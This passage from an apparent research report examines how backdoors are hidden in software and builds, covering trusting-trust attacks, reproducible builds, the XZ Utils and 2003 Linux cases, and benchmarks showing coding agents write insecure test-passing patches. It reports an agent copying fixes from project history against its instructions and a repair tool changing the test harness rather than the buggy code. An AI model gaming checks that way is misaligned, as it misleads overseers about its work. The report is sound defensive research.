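One objection is that two compilers might share a fault. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler accepts this finding but argues that it matters little for deliberate backdoors. Two programmers may easily misunderstand the same difficult rule, but they are very unlikely to write the same self-copying backdoor by accident. The compilers also have to agree on only one input, the source code under test, whereas Knight and Leveson tried a million.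 The method could still miss an honest mistake that both compilers share, but it isn't meant to find those.

Wheeler supported the method with a formal proof, which one computer program generated and another checked. The proof shows that if the method's assumptions hold, a match means the binary corresponds to its source. An attacker can therefore defeat the method only by making one of those assumptions false. Wheeler also tried the method on GCC, a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler and a deliberately corrupted version of the Lisp compiler, and it detected the corrupted one. A mismatch does not prove malice, however, because an accidental bug or an uncontrolled detail of the build can also cause one.

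As far as Wheeler knows, the first public use of the method outside his own work was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler used as a starting point for building other software. Developers rebuilt it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC and got the same binary each time. Wheeler welcomed the result but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three systems shared many components and all used some version of GCC.

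### Letting strangers rebuild the program

Diverse double-compiling checks compilers, but users also need to know that other programs match their source. An attacker who breaks into the computer that builds a program can add a backdoor without touching the source or the compiler. Someone else can check for this by building the program from the same source and comparing the results, but until recently this seldom worked, because even two untampered builds usually differed.

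A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source in the same specified environment gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Many build tools include irrelevant details in their output, which can make two builds of the same source differ. When Cox ran Thompson's code, two copies of the altered compiler differed because each contained the name of its source file. Drexel and colleagues cite 422 documented causes of such differences, of which 30% involved dates and times, 17% randomness and 16% the location of files on the builder's computer.

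Fear of theft drove much of the early progress. The developers of Bitcoin's main program made its builds reproducible in 2011 to ensure that nobody had altered the distributed version to steal users' money. Tor Browser, which protects its users' anonymity, followed two years later. This encouraged developers of Debian to try the same on a much bigger scale. Debian is a Linux distribution, a complete operating system made up of thousands of separately maintained packages.

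As of November 2023, 95.2% of the packages in one version of Debian were reproducible, but no large distribution required reproducibility. Drexel and colleagues predicted that Debian could reach 100% only by refusing unreproducible packages, and that this would be controversial. In May 2026, Debian's release team announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, added that there would be exceptions, though he hoped their number would fall.

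Published reproducibility rates can measure different things. A dashboard run by the Reproducible Builds project has shown 96.3% of 37,679 source packages as reproducible for Debian's next release. Gevers describes the tests behind that dashboard as a stress test. Another service tries to reproduce the binaries that Debian ships, using records of how Debian built them, and Gevers argues that this is what matters to users. *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Sibaud, 2026) reports that when the new rule came in, about 98% of the packages that work on any type of processor were reproducible, with 23,371 successes and 414 failures.

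Reproducibility varies widely across other collections of software. A February report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises research in which over 90% of more than 80,000 packages for the Nix package manager were reproducible. It also describes a study of 2,000 projects with instructions for building Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Of these projects, 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible without changes to the build setup. Python's main package index still has no defined way to do reproducible builds, according to Cannon (2026) in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*.

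*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) argues that reproducible builds benefit users only if independent verifiers rebuild programs and the software that installs packages warns about mismatches or blocks them. It reports no known package manager or app store that did so at the time. By June 2026, the Reproducible Builds project could cite a demonstration in which an installation succeeds only if all the packages involved are reproducible.

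Rebuilding can also reveal problems unrelated to malice. When Drexel and colleagues set up their own verifier for the Arch Linux distribution, they found a packaging fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, a tool that helps websites set up encrypted connections.

### When every rebuilder shares the same tool

Reproducible builds do not answer Thompson's attack. If all the verifiers use the same altered compiler, they all get the same backdoored program and report a match. Diverse double-compiling solves this problem for compilers, but other tools also handle a program during the build.

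Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, demonstrated the attack with strip, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished binaries. They worked with NixOS, a Linux distribution that uses about twenty ready-made programs to build everything else from source. They assumed that an attacker could replace one of those programs but not change any source code or build instructions.

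The altered strip spread to later copies of itself and from there to other programs. Malka and colleagues then built a complete graphical installer for NixOS, which contained 3,791 programs that a user could start from the command line. All except Firefox carried the researchers' harmless marker, a line of text that appeared when the program started. Firefox was unmarked because its build instructions switch strip off. Every package built, and none of the distribution's functional tests failed.

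Replacing the compiler would not have revealed this, because the same altered strip would have processed the programs on both sides of the comparison. Rebuilding from the same starting programs would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. The result doesn't contradict Wheeler's proof, which assumes a trusted environment that includes tools such as strip. But it shows that a defender needs to vary more than the compiler. Malka and colleagues deliberately made the prototype easy to detect.

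### Starting from a few hundred bytes

A more radical answer is to reduce the number of ready-made programs that anyone has to trust. Developers call these programs the seed, and they call building the rest of the system from them bootstrapping. The seed in NixOS includes a full C compiler, which is far too large for anyone to check by reading its machine code.

Guix, another distribution, has reduced its seed to a few hundred bytes, which is small enough for a person to inspect byte by byte. The developers use the seed to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source code, use that tool to build the next in the same way, and continue until they have a modern compiler. GNU Mes is one of the intermediate tools. The process therefore doesn't rely on a large, unreadable binary in which an alteration could be hidden.

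Guix's developers described the complete process in 2023, and others have since looked for different starting points. In early 2026, Laurent Huberdeau presented pnut, a C compiler that can build itself from readable source code and a standard command shell, the program that runs typed commands on Unix-like systems. Many versions of this shell exist, so a defender could repeat the build with several and compare the results. Huberdeau recommends this approach for diverse double-compiling.

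Go's developers avoid the problem of self-compiling compilers in a less demanding way. They build each new version of the compiler with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to version 1.4, which was written in C. Anyone can repeat the whole sequence without a compiler ever having to compile itself. They still have to trust the C compiler at the start, but they can choose which one to use.

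All of these methods also run on a processor, and Thompson warned that flaws there would be even harder to find. Wheeler's method could in principle check hardware, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Wheeler cites research in which an attacker could sabotage a processor during manufacture by adding as little as a single logic gate, one of a chip's basic switching elements.

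### Dishonest source code passes every check

Diverse double-compiling, reproducible builds and bootstrapping help to establish that a program matches its source code, but they can't establish that the source is free of malice. Wheeler says this about his own method, and gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that turned out in 2016 to be adding code to people's programs that reported on how they ran. If the compiler's source contains instructions to do this, checking that the binary matches the source will not reveal them. Someone still has to read the source, along with the parent compiler's source if there is a separate parent.

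This still makes the reviewer's job far easier, because programmers are used to reading source code, and checking the machine code of a full-sized compiler by hand is impractical.

Åkesson's warhead detector would pass all three checks, because its flaw is in the source. Rebuilding would also have reproduced the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, because the malicious material was already in the released files builders started from. Cox thinks attackers rarely need anything as elaborate as Thompson's method, because people routinely download and run code from strangers and almost nobody checks it. Wheeler takes the compiler attack more seriously, because a successful one could give an attacker control over a huge number of computers and might last for years.

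A coding agent resembles a compiler in that it turns a request into code, but it produces source code that a reviewer can read. If an agent's patch contains a backdoor, a faithful compiler will translate the backdoor along with everything else, so the finished program will match its source.

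## Has malice been hidden this way in real projects?

Contest entrants explained their tricks to the judges, and Thompson described his in a lecture. People who attack real software seldom explain what they did, so others have to work it out from code, server records and old emails. Three attempts on widely used open-source projects left enough evidence to compare closely: an intruder's change to Linux in 2003, a set of patches that two university researchers sent to Linux in 2020, and the backdoor in XZ Utils in 2024.

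### A missing equals sign in Linux

In 2003 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, kept the master copy of their code in a system called BitKeeper. Some of them disliked BitKeeper, so its maker, BitMover, also provided a copy in another system, CVS. Scripts generated the CVS copy from the master, and nobody was supposed to change it directly. On 5 November, Larry McVoy of BitMover found a change in the CVS copy that was not in the master.

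The change added two lines to wait4, a function that lets a program wait for something to happen. The lines looked like a routine check that would return an error if a program belonging to user number zero called the function with a combination of options that the documentation forbids. User number zero is "root", who may do anything on the machine. C uses one equals sign for "set equal to" and two for "is equal to", and the intruder had written one. As the computer scientist Ed Felten explains in Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013), the line therefore set the user number to zero instead of checking whether it was zero. Any program that made the forbidden call would gain full control of the computer.

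Felten thought an expert reading casually would take the lines for harmless error checking, and only a very careful one would spot the missing equals sign. Ordinary use would not have revealed it either, since normal programs have no reason to make a forbidden call. A test of the supposed error check would have failed, because the line stores a zero, which C treats as false, so the code never returns the error.

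The change never went through review. Someone had apparently broken into the CVS server and inserted it there. The CVS record falsely named David Miller, a long-standing kernel developer, as its author, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Back-Door Hack Attempt Discovered* (2003).

An automatic comparison exposed the change without anyone having to notice the missing equals sign. Every night, BitMover's scripts calculated checksums (short values that change if a file changes) for the public CVS copy and an internal one, and sent an email if they differed. In *Re: BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003), McVoy says he noticed the problem in the morning, made sure that his own export software had not caused it, and had repaired the copy by the afternoon. The change also lacked the link to a BitKeeper record that every genuine change carried.

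Accounts differ on how close the attempt came to succeeding. Jonathan Corbet, writing in LWN's *The upcoming security fight* that November, thought it had no chance of reaching the official kernel, because changes flowed from BitKeeper to CVS and never back. McVoy worried that a developer working from the CVS copy might have unknowingly included the backdoor in a patch. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, or one of his senior colleagues would still have had to accept that patch. Corbet noted that they read code before accepting it, but conceded that a forged message in a trusted contributor's name might succeed.

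Nobody has identified the intruder. Within a week, Douglas Jones of the University of Iowa cited the change as an example of what inspectors of voting-machine code must be ready to catch. McCullagh (2003) reproduced his message in *How a backdoor in the Linux kernel was thwarted, from RISKS*. Horn's vote-counting contest followed a year later.

### Small fixes under false names

The 2003 intruder bypassed the kernel's reviewers. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota set out to test whether a stranger could get a vulnerability past those reviewers. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, describes "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a project's code). These are small patches that fix a minor problem but create a more serious one.

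Many vulnerabilities need several conditions at once, and the idea depends on this. In a "use-after-free", a program gives up a piece of memory but keeps using it, although the memory may by then contain something else. If the existing code contains one half of this error, a patch only has to supply the other. The patch can look like a sensible repair, even though it does harm in combination with code that the reviewer may not be looking at. This also happens by accident. Wu and Lu describe an earlier one-line patch that seemed to correct the kernel's memory bookkeeping but created a use-after-free that lasted five years.

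Using their tools, Wu and Lu found more than 6,000 places in the kernel where only one condition for a use-after-free was missing. They also traced 138 known kernel vulnerabilities, 9.8% of those whose origin they could identify, to patches of fewer than 30 lines that were supposed to fix something minor.

For the experiment, the researchers prepared three patches of fewer than five lines each. One added an error message, one released memory that the kernel had failed to release, and one corrected a count of how many parts of the kernel were using an object. Each addressed a real problem but also contained a use-after-free. According to the paper, as soon as a maintainer approved a patch by email, the researchers pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supplied a correct one. They presented the experiment as proof that the attack was practical.

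The paper also estimates how often maintainers catch such flaws, using a different set of patches. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs from patches submitted between 2015 and 2020 and calculated the share that maintainers had blocked rather than merged. That share was 56.6% in their comparison group and 19.4% for bugs that depended on two parts of the kernel running at the same time. Nothing suggests that anyone planted these bugs, so the figures measure how often reviewers catch honest mistakes.

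The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, accepted the paper and later investigated it. The IEEE S&P program committee (2021) found the paper's description of the patches ambiguous and in places misleading, and concluded that the experiments did not convincingly support the paper's main claims. The committee counted five patches from two anonymous email addresses. One was unrelated to the study, and the researchers had sent it from the wrong account by mistake. Another was a valid fix because the researchers had made an error in planting the bug, according to an LWN report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The remaining three did contain bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because of the bugs.

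The committee says the valid patch entered the kernel, but the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says all four of the study's patches stopped at the review stage. Either way, no deliberate flaw from the study entered the kernel.

### The cost of suspicion

In April 2021 the same research group sent the kernel developers more patches of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions, thought they were another experiment. LWN quotes his reply, "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches." He banned the university from contributing and proposed to undo 190 of its earlier patches. The university says its researchers sent the April patches in good faith, but concedes they were unnecessary.

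Kernel developers then rechecked every contribution they could link to the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* lists the results, which the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board published. Of 435 commits, 349 were correct, 39 were faulty and still needed fixing, and later commits had already fixed another 25. The other 22 no longer mattered, predated the research group, or, in one case, was removed at the author's request. David Wheeler, commenting under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), noted that the board thanked 85 developers for this work.

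Reviewers had therefore let through 64 faulty patches that, according to the university, were submitted in good faith, and had stopped three that contained deliberate flaws. This doesn't show that reviewers are better at stopping malice than mistakes, because three patches are far too few for such a comparison and not every faulty patch creates a vulnerability.

Sarah Jamie Lewis and other researchers had already objected to the study in December 2020. They wrote to the conference's chairs, in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study appeared to be an experiment on the kernel's developers. The university's ethics board had ruled that it was not research on human subjects. But the team behind the study had asked for that ruling only after the experiment, and the program committee later found that the team had given the board too little detail. The committee also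 criticised the deception, the failure to debrief the developers, and the risk of accidentally introducing a bug into critical software. It thought a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as valuable scientifically, with much less potential for harm.

In *An open letter to the Linux community*, the researchers said they kept the study secret because maintainers who had given permission would have been on the lookout for the patches. Such forewarning is a real difficulty, and it also affects the judges of underhanded code contests. But when Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April, they accepted that they should have asked the community's leaders to approve the work first. That would not necessarily have meant warning every reviewer. They said they withdrew the paper because they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study or have others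 treat it as a model.

### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

XZ Utils consists of compression tools and a library, liblzma, that other programs use to compress data. Lasse Collin had maintained the project since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to its mailing list. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) traces the following two years and five months.

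Jia Tan sent more patches, which seem fine even in hindsight. In spring 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began complaining on the list about slow progress and calling for a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Cox thinks the complainers were probably invented to push Collin into giving up some control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

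Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, sorted Jia Tan's activity by type and found that it shifted from writing code in 2022 to maintenance in 2023, including translations, the build system and CI. The project needed this work, but it also gave the attacker influence over the automatic checks. In March 2023 Jia Tan redirected bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software, to an address of their own. In July Jia Tan switched off a feature that the backdoor would later use, but only for the OSS-Fuzz tests. Cox allows that this change may have been innocent in itself.

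On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several test files to the project. Developers test compression software on damaged and unusual files, and the project's notes had long warned that many of its test files were handmade and had no readable source. The new files contained most of the backdoor in disguised form. Freund, who discovered the backdoor, reported that no test in the next release used them (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024).

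The files did nothing on their own. A build script extracted the hidden code and put it into the finished library. The malicious version of this script was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Jia Tan prepared for each new version. Many Linux distributions build their packages from such archives. Someone reading the project's public source on GitHub would not have found this version. A difference between the archive and the public source would not have seemed suspicious, because release archives normally include extra files that make building easier.

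The backdoor targeted a different program, OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not need liblzma, but some distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and manages a system's services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check cryptographic signatures. An attacker who held a particular private key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

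The trigger depended on a secret cryptographic key, so a tester could not have found it even by trying every input. Logins gave the usual result for anyone without the key.

The attack also passed the checks that distributions normally rely on. Jia Tan, by then a legitimate maintainer, had signed the archives, as Collin confirmed in Tukaani's *xz backdoor*. Debian took version 5.6.0 into its "unstable" branch two days after its release and into "testing" on 5 March. Fedora included the backdoored library in a beta version.

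One automatic check, Valgrind, did begin to report errors in liblzma on Red Hat's distributions in early March. Valgrind is a memory checker, a type of tool that Wheeler included among his five countermeasures. But Jia Tan was the one who had to explain the errors. Jia Tan published a supposed fix unrelated to the real cause, then replaced the test files with corrected versions, on the pretext that the new files would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

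Andres Freund, who develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks he had noticed that remote logins on a development version of Debian used a surprising amount of processor time, and he had also seen the Valgrind errors. In one of his measurements, a rejected login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 because the backdoor was searching the computer's memory for the functions it needed. He first suspected Debian's package, then found that the problem came from XZ itself. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0 and before most distributions had included it in their stable versions. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2024-3094 in the public catalogue of known flaws.

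Freund considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the false fixes on several mailing lists. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

### Source, build and trust

Of these cases, the 2003 change to Linux is the closest to a contest entry. Its flaw is in two lines of readable C and could pass for a common mistake. The Minnesota patches were also in plain source, but a reviewer could understand every line and still miss the harm. The same was true of Birr-Pixton's contest patch to GnuPG.

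The XZ backdoor was hidden mainly in the build process. Like Thompson's compiler, it added code to the finished program that did not appear in the ordinary source code. It was easier to detect than Thompson's because it left evidence in files that anyone could download. A suspicious reader could have compared the release archive with the public source, or asked why no test used the new test files. Unlike Thompson's, it did not copy itself into later versions of its tools. Cox comments that the attack was "not at trusting trust levels yet", though Jia Tan was about to become a listed maintainer of the compression code in the Linux kernel.

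Jia Tan also made a change much like an entry to the Underhanded C Contest. Landlock is a Linux feature that limits what a program can do, which reduces the damage if an attacker takes the program over. XZ's build process checks whether Landlock is available by trying to compile a small test program. In February 2024 Jia Tan introduced a typing error that stopped the test program from compiling, so the build process always treated Landlock as missing and left the protection out. According to the project's records, Collin applied the change, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the error. An honest programmer could easily have made it, and its purpose remains unclear.

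Trust in a person mattered far more in XZ than in either Linux case. Because Jia Tan was a maintainer, distributions accepted the archives and users accepted the explanations for the Valgrind errors. The 2003 intruder acted under David Miller's name. Wu and Lu used accounts with no reputation and could rely only on the usual assumption that people who send patches mean well.

McVoy noticed the intruder's change because it had no record of approval, and Freund noticed Jia Tan's because it added half a second of work to each login. Neither began by reading the harmful code. A patch written by a coding agent in response to a hostile issue would arrive by the normal route with its records in order, and it need not slow anything down, so defenders could not expect similar clues.

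### Why the known cases cannot give a success rate

None of the three attempts is known to have harmed any user, but that doesn't show that open-source projects are good at stopping such attacks, because successful attacks that nobody discovers can't be counted. Suppose that attackers make 20 attempts and reviewers stop five of them. Of the 15 backdoors that get in, someone eventually finds two. The public then knows only about the seven attempts that were discovered, even though three-quarters of the attempts got past review. Calculating the true success rate requires the number of undiscovered backdoors and the total number of attempts, and nobody has either figure for real projects.

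Wu and Lu's catch rates have a similar gap. The rates include merged bugs that someone later found but not those still undiscovered, so Wu and Lu call their figures upper bounds. The figures may not be true upper bounds, though, because the count of blocked bugs could also be incomplete. A maintainer who rejects a patch for some other reason may never notice or record the bug in it, and this may have happened to some of the researchers' own patches.

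Finding a flaw does not always show whether it was deliberate. Felten contrasts the 2003 attempt with a serious bug that appeared in Debian in 2006. Some people wondered whether the US National Security Agency had planted the bug, but another writer on the same site concluded that it probably had not. In the XZ case, someone using the name Hans Jansen contributed the feature that the backdoor later exploited. Przymus and Durieux consider it unclear whether those patches were genuine improvements. Cox notes that someone using the same name urged Debian to adopt the backdoored version in March 2024, and that Jansen otherwise does not seem to exist online. In 2021, Kroah-Hartman mistook poor work for sabotage.

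The kind of controlled experiment the program committee suggested would avoid these problems, because the researchers would know which flaws they had planted.

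## How often are agents' test-passing patches insecure without an attacker?

Controlled experiments of this kind are easier to run on coding agents than on kernel maintainers, because researchers can give an agent the same task many times without deceiving anyone. But the results mean little without a baseline, since agents also write insecure code when nobody is attacking them. Suppose an agent adds a certain flaw to 50% of its patches when given a hostile issue, and to 10% when given an honest issue describing the same bug. The attack accounts for 40 of the 50 percentage points.

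### Rebuilding features that people once got wrong

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from vulnerabilities that developers had found and fixed. "Vibe coding" means telling an agent what a program should do and accepting its code with little checking. The version presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has 186 Python tasks covering 79 kinds of weakness from a public catalogue.

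Each task starts from a real commit that fixed a vulnerability and changed the project's tests. The researchers reverted to the version just before the fix, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable. They had a coding agent delete the feature's code and write a request to rebuild it that described what the feature should do but not how to make it safe. The agent under test gets this request and the rest of the project. The reference solutions average 175 lines, so each task is much bigger than a typical bug fix.

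Zhao and colleagues evaluated the result with functional tests, which come from the project as it stood before the fix, and security tests, which developers added with the fix. They ran both sets on three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail both, the old vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass everything. They also checked each security test by hand and revised any that required one particular way of writing the code.

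They then tried three agent programs (the software that gives a model its tools) with four models each. SWE-agent, an open-source program, did best on function when it used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Of its solutions, 57.0% passed the functional tests, and 11.8% passed the security tests as well. Both figures are shares of all 186 tasks, so the insecure share of the working solutions is

(57.0 − 11.8) / 57.0 ≈ 79.3%.

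For the other eleven combinations, the same calculation gives between 59% and 86%.

One insecure solution was for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a password against the stored version. Django's secure code runs a dummy check when an account has no usable password, so that the function always takes about the same time. The agent's code returned immediately in such cases. Its results were all correct, but an attacker who timed them could work out which usernames existed.

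Warnings made little difference. The agents already had a general reminder to consider security. When the researchers also told SWE-agent which kind of weakness each task involved, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked, secure or not, fell slightly. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list before starting, 14.5% of its solutions both worked and were secure, but only 50.0% worked.

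### Newer models on the same tasks

Models have improved a lot since then. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, tests newer ones on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes and publishes the scores as the Agent Security League. It tells the agents to follow good security practice and excludes a few tasks whose security tests require details an agent is very unlikely to guess.

The League first had to deal with copying, because each project's recorded history still contained the original fix. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this history in 163 of the 200 tasks, although its instructions forbade it. Models can also remember a fix from their training data. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.4% for working and secure code when the League counted remembered solutions, and 32.4% when it did not (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top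 spot*). The published scores treat remembered solutions as failures, so they are a better guide to new code, which has no published fix to remember.

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also reports recent figures for the 186 tasks, as a baseline for testing a method that feeds demonstrated attacks back to an agent. With the model GPT-5.4, the open-source agent program OpenCode passed the functional tests on 93.01% of the tasks and both the functional and security tests on 28.49%. The table compares this with the original result and League entries from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, and Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026).

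| Agent program and model | Worked | Worked and secure | Insecure share of working patches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79.3% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 86.8% | Endor Labs |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 71.7% | Endor Labs |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | 28.5% | 69.4% | Le and colleagues |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56.1% | Haynes |
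| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58.5% | Haynes |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57.1% | Haynes |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 43.1% | Endor Labs |

In early 2026, the gains were almost entirely in writing code that worked. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code far more often than Claude 4 Sonnet had, but secure code no more often. Security has improved since. By September, 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working patches were also secure, but the other 57% still had the old vulnerability. Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are within three percentage points of one another on this measure. Memorization does not explain Astra's result, since *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) found no confirmed case of copying or recall among Astra's solutions.

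The lower figure for Fable 5.2, 43.1%, is harder to interpret because it describes a smaller and different set of patches. The League discarded 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions because the model had memorized the original fix. Its score for code that both works and is secure is about the same as Fable 5.1's.

The OpenCode figures are only roughly comparable with the League's, because Le and colleagues used acceptance rules that allow some failed tests. Results also depend on the agent program. Averaged over OpenCode, SWE-agent and Claude Code, GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 68.82% of the tasks and both the functional and security tests on 20.25%.

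A secure patch and an insecure one can differ only in the order of two steps. One League task concerns the compiler for Vyper, another language for smart contracts. When a program rearranges a list and stores the result in the same list, the compiled code has to copy the data before it records the new length. Fable 5.1 put these steps in the right order. Haynes points out that if someone swapped them, every functional test in the project would still pass, but the compiled program could write outside the list.

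### Looking for flaws without a ready-made test

The security tests in SusVibes check for vulnerabilities that somebody had already found. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, published in September 2026, Bai, Waseem and colleagues used more general tools to look for what they call silent failures, patches that pass the functional checks but are insecure. They ran seven agent programs on 150 Python tasks. In some tasks the agents had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in others they had to repair a known vulnerability. The agents produced 1,030 usable results, all with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

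Each patch went through four levels of checks. Level 0 tests whether the code is valid Python. Level 1 tests whether it works, using any tests that come with the task. Level 2 runs Bandit, a static analysis tool, and level 3 estimates how easily an attacker could exploit the code. A researcher read the 252 patches that passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3, confirmed 170 as silent failures, and dismissed the rest as false alarms.

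In almost half of the confirmed cases (82), the agent left out a protection that the task called for, most often by keeping a dangerous function that was already in the code. In 36 cases, it added a protection that was incomplete or that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, the patch introduced a new vulnerability.

The weak point is level 3, which does not involve trying an attack. It is a points system based on patterns in the code. A patch gains points for taking in outside data and for using dangerous operations, and loses some for safe practices. Suppose that a patch takes data from a web request (4 points) and runs a system command (10 points). The rule multiplies the 10 points by 1.5 because outside data is present, and by 1.3 if the task is about that very weakness:

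4 + 10 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 23.5.

A score of 15 or more counts as a failure. Although Bai and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold from their own first batch of results, the confirmed failures average only 11.4 points, and those in which a required protection was missing altogether average 5.8. A missing check leaves little for a pattern to match. Many of the confirmed cases must have reached the researcher through Bandit instead, and the researcher did not read any flaw that both tools missed.

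The study is better evidence of how agents go wrong than of how often they do. Dividing 170 by 1,030 gives 16.5%, but this is not the rate at which test-passing patches are insecure, because the 1,030 results include some that failed the functional checks and the 170 leave out whatever the tools missed. The researchers also picked many of the tasks to fill gaps in their list of failure types.

### Patches that stop one exploit

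Even a patch meant to repair a vulnerability can pass its test without doing so. Researchers often demonstrate a vulnerability with a proof of concept, an input that makes the program crash or misbehave. Automatic repair tools commonly count a patch as successful if that input no longer causes the crash. For *CodeMechanic* (August 2026), Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues read such patches from three tools, which had up to five attempts at each of 101 memory errors from real C and C++ programs.

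| Tool | Patches that stopped the crash | Judged correct | Equivalent to the developers' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 |

Of the 132 patches that stopped the crash, 58 (44%) broke something the program was supposed to do. The standard for "correct" was generous, because a patch could meet it by blocking the reported memory access while leaving related problems alone. Only 26 patches did the same job as the developers' own repair.

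PatchAgent stopped one crash in a video decoder by changing the program that fed test data to the decoder, which left the decoder itself vulnerable. CodeMechanic, which Zheng and colleagues built, has a more modest aim than the other two tools. It adds a check that shuts the program down just before the dangerous memory access, to give developers time to prepare a proper repair. But in one patch the check contained a memory address from a particular run, so it might not work in the next.

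All three tools used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and newer models would probably do better, but the test is equally weak whichever model is used. The typical SWE-bench task also has just one test that checks whether the reported problem is fixed.

### How far these rates generalise

The SusVibes percentages apply to an unusual set of tasks, all involving code that a developer once wrote insecurely. Many everyday patches, such as a correction to an error message, offer few opportunities for a security flaw. If, for illustration, one working patch in twenty involved code like that in SusVibes, and 57% of those were insecure, these flaws would affect about 3% of all working patches. The true share of patches involving such code will differ from project to project.

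The selection also makes it impossible to say whether agents are worse than people, because the researchers chose only features that the original developers had got wrong, 186 in all. Chen, Huang and colleagues make a similar complaint about existing benchmarks in *SecureVibeBench*, which offers 105 C and C++ tasks that recreate the situations in which people introduced the vulnerabilities.

SusVibes is too lenient in one respect. The security tests for each task, 3.5 on average, check for only one known vulnerability, so a solution that counts as secure may contain a different one.

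Other tests show the same gap between working code and secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study of four recent models on 200 tasks, paid for by the security company Checkmarx. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was meant to provoke. Veracode, another security company, uses a different kind of test. In July, it found that 56% of AI-written code passed its security checks, according to *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026), but it has since updated its ranking. Checkmarx, Veracode and Endor Labs all profit from worry about insecure code, but the academic results are consistent with theirs.

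An attack success rate should be compared with how often the same agent produces the attacker's chosen flaw when it works on the same bugs with honest issues. None of these percentages can serve as that baseline. SusVibes measures how often agents fail to prevent a particular old flaw when they build a feature. An attacker who files an issue wants a flaw they have chosen to appear in a bug fix, and an agent may seldom produce that flaw by accident.

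### What a flaw reveals about intent

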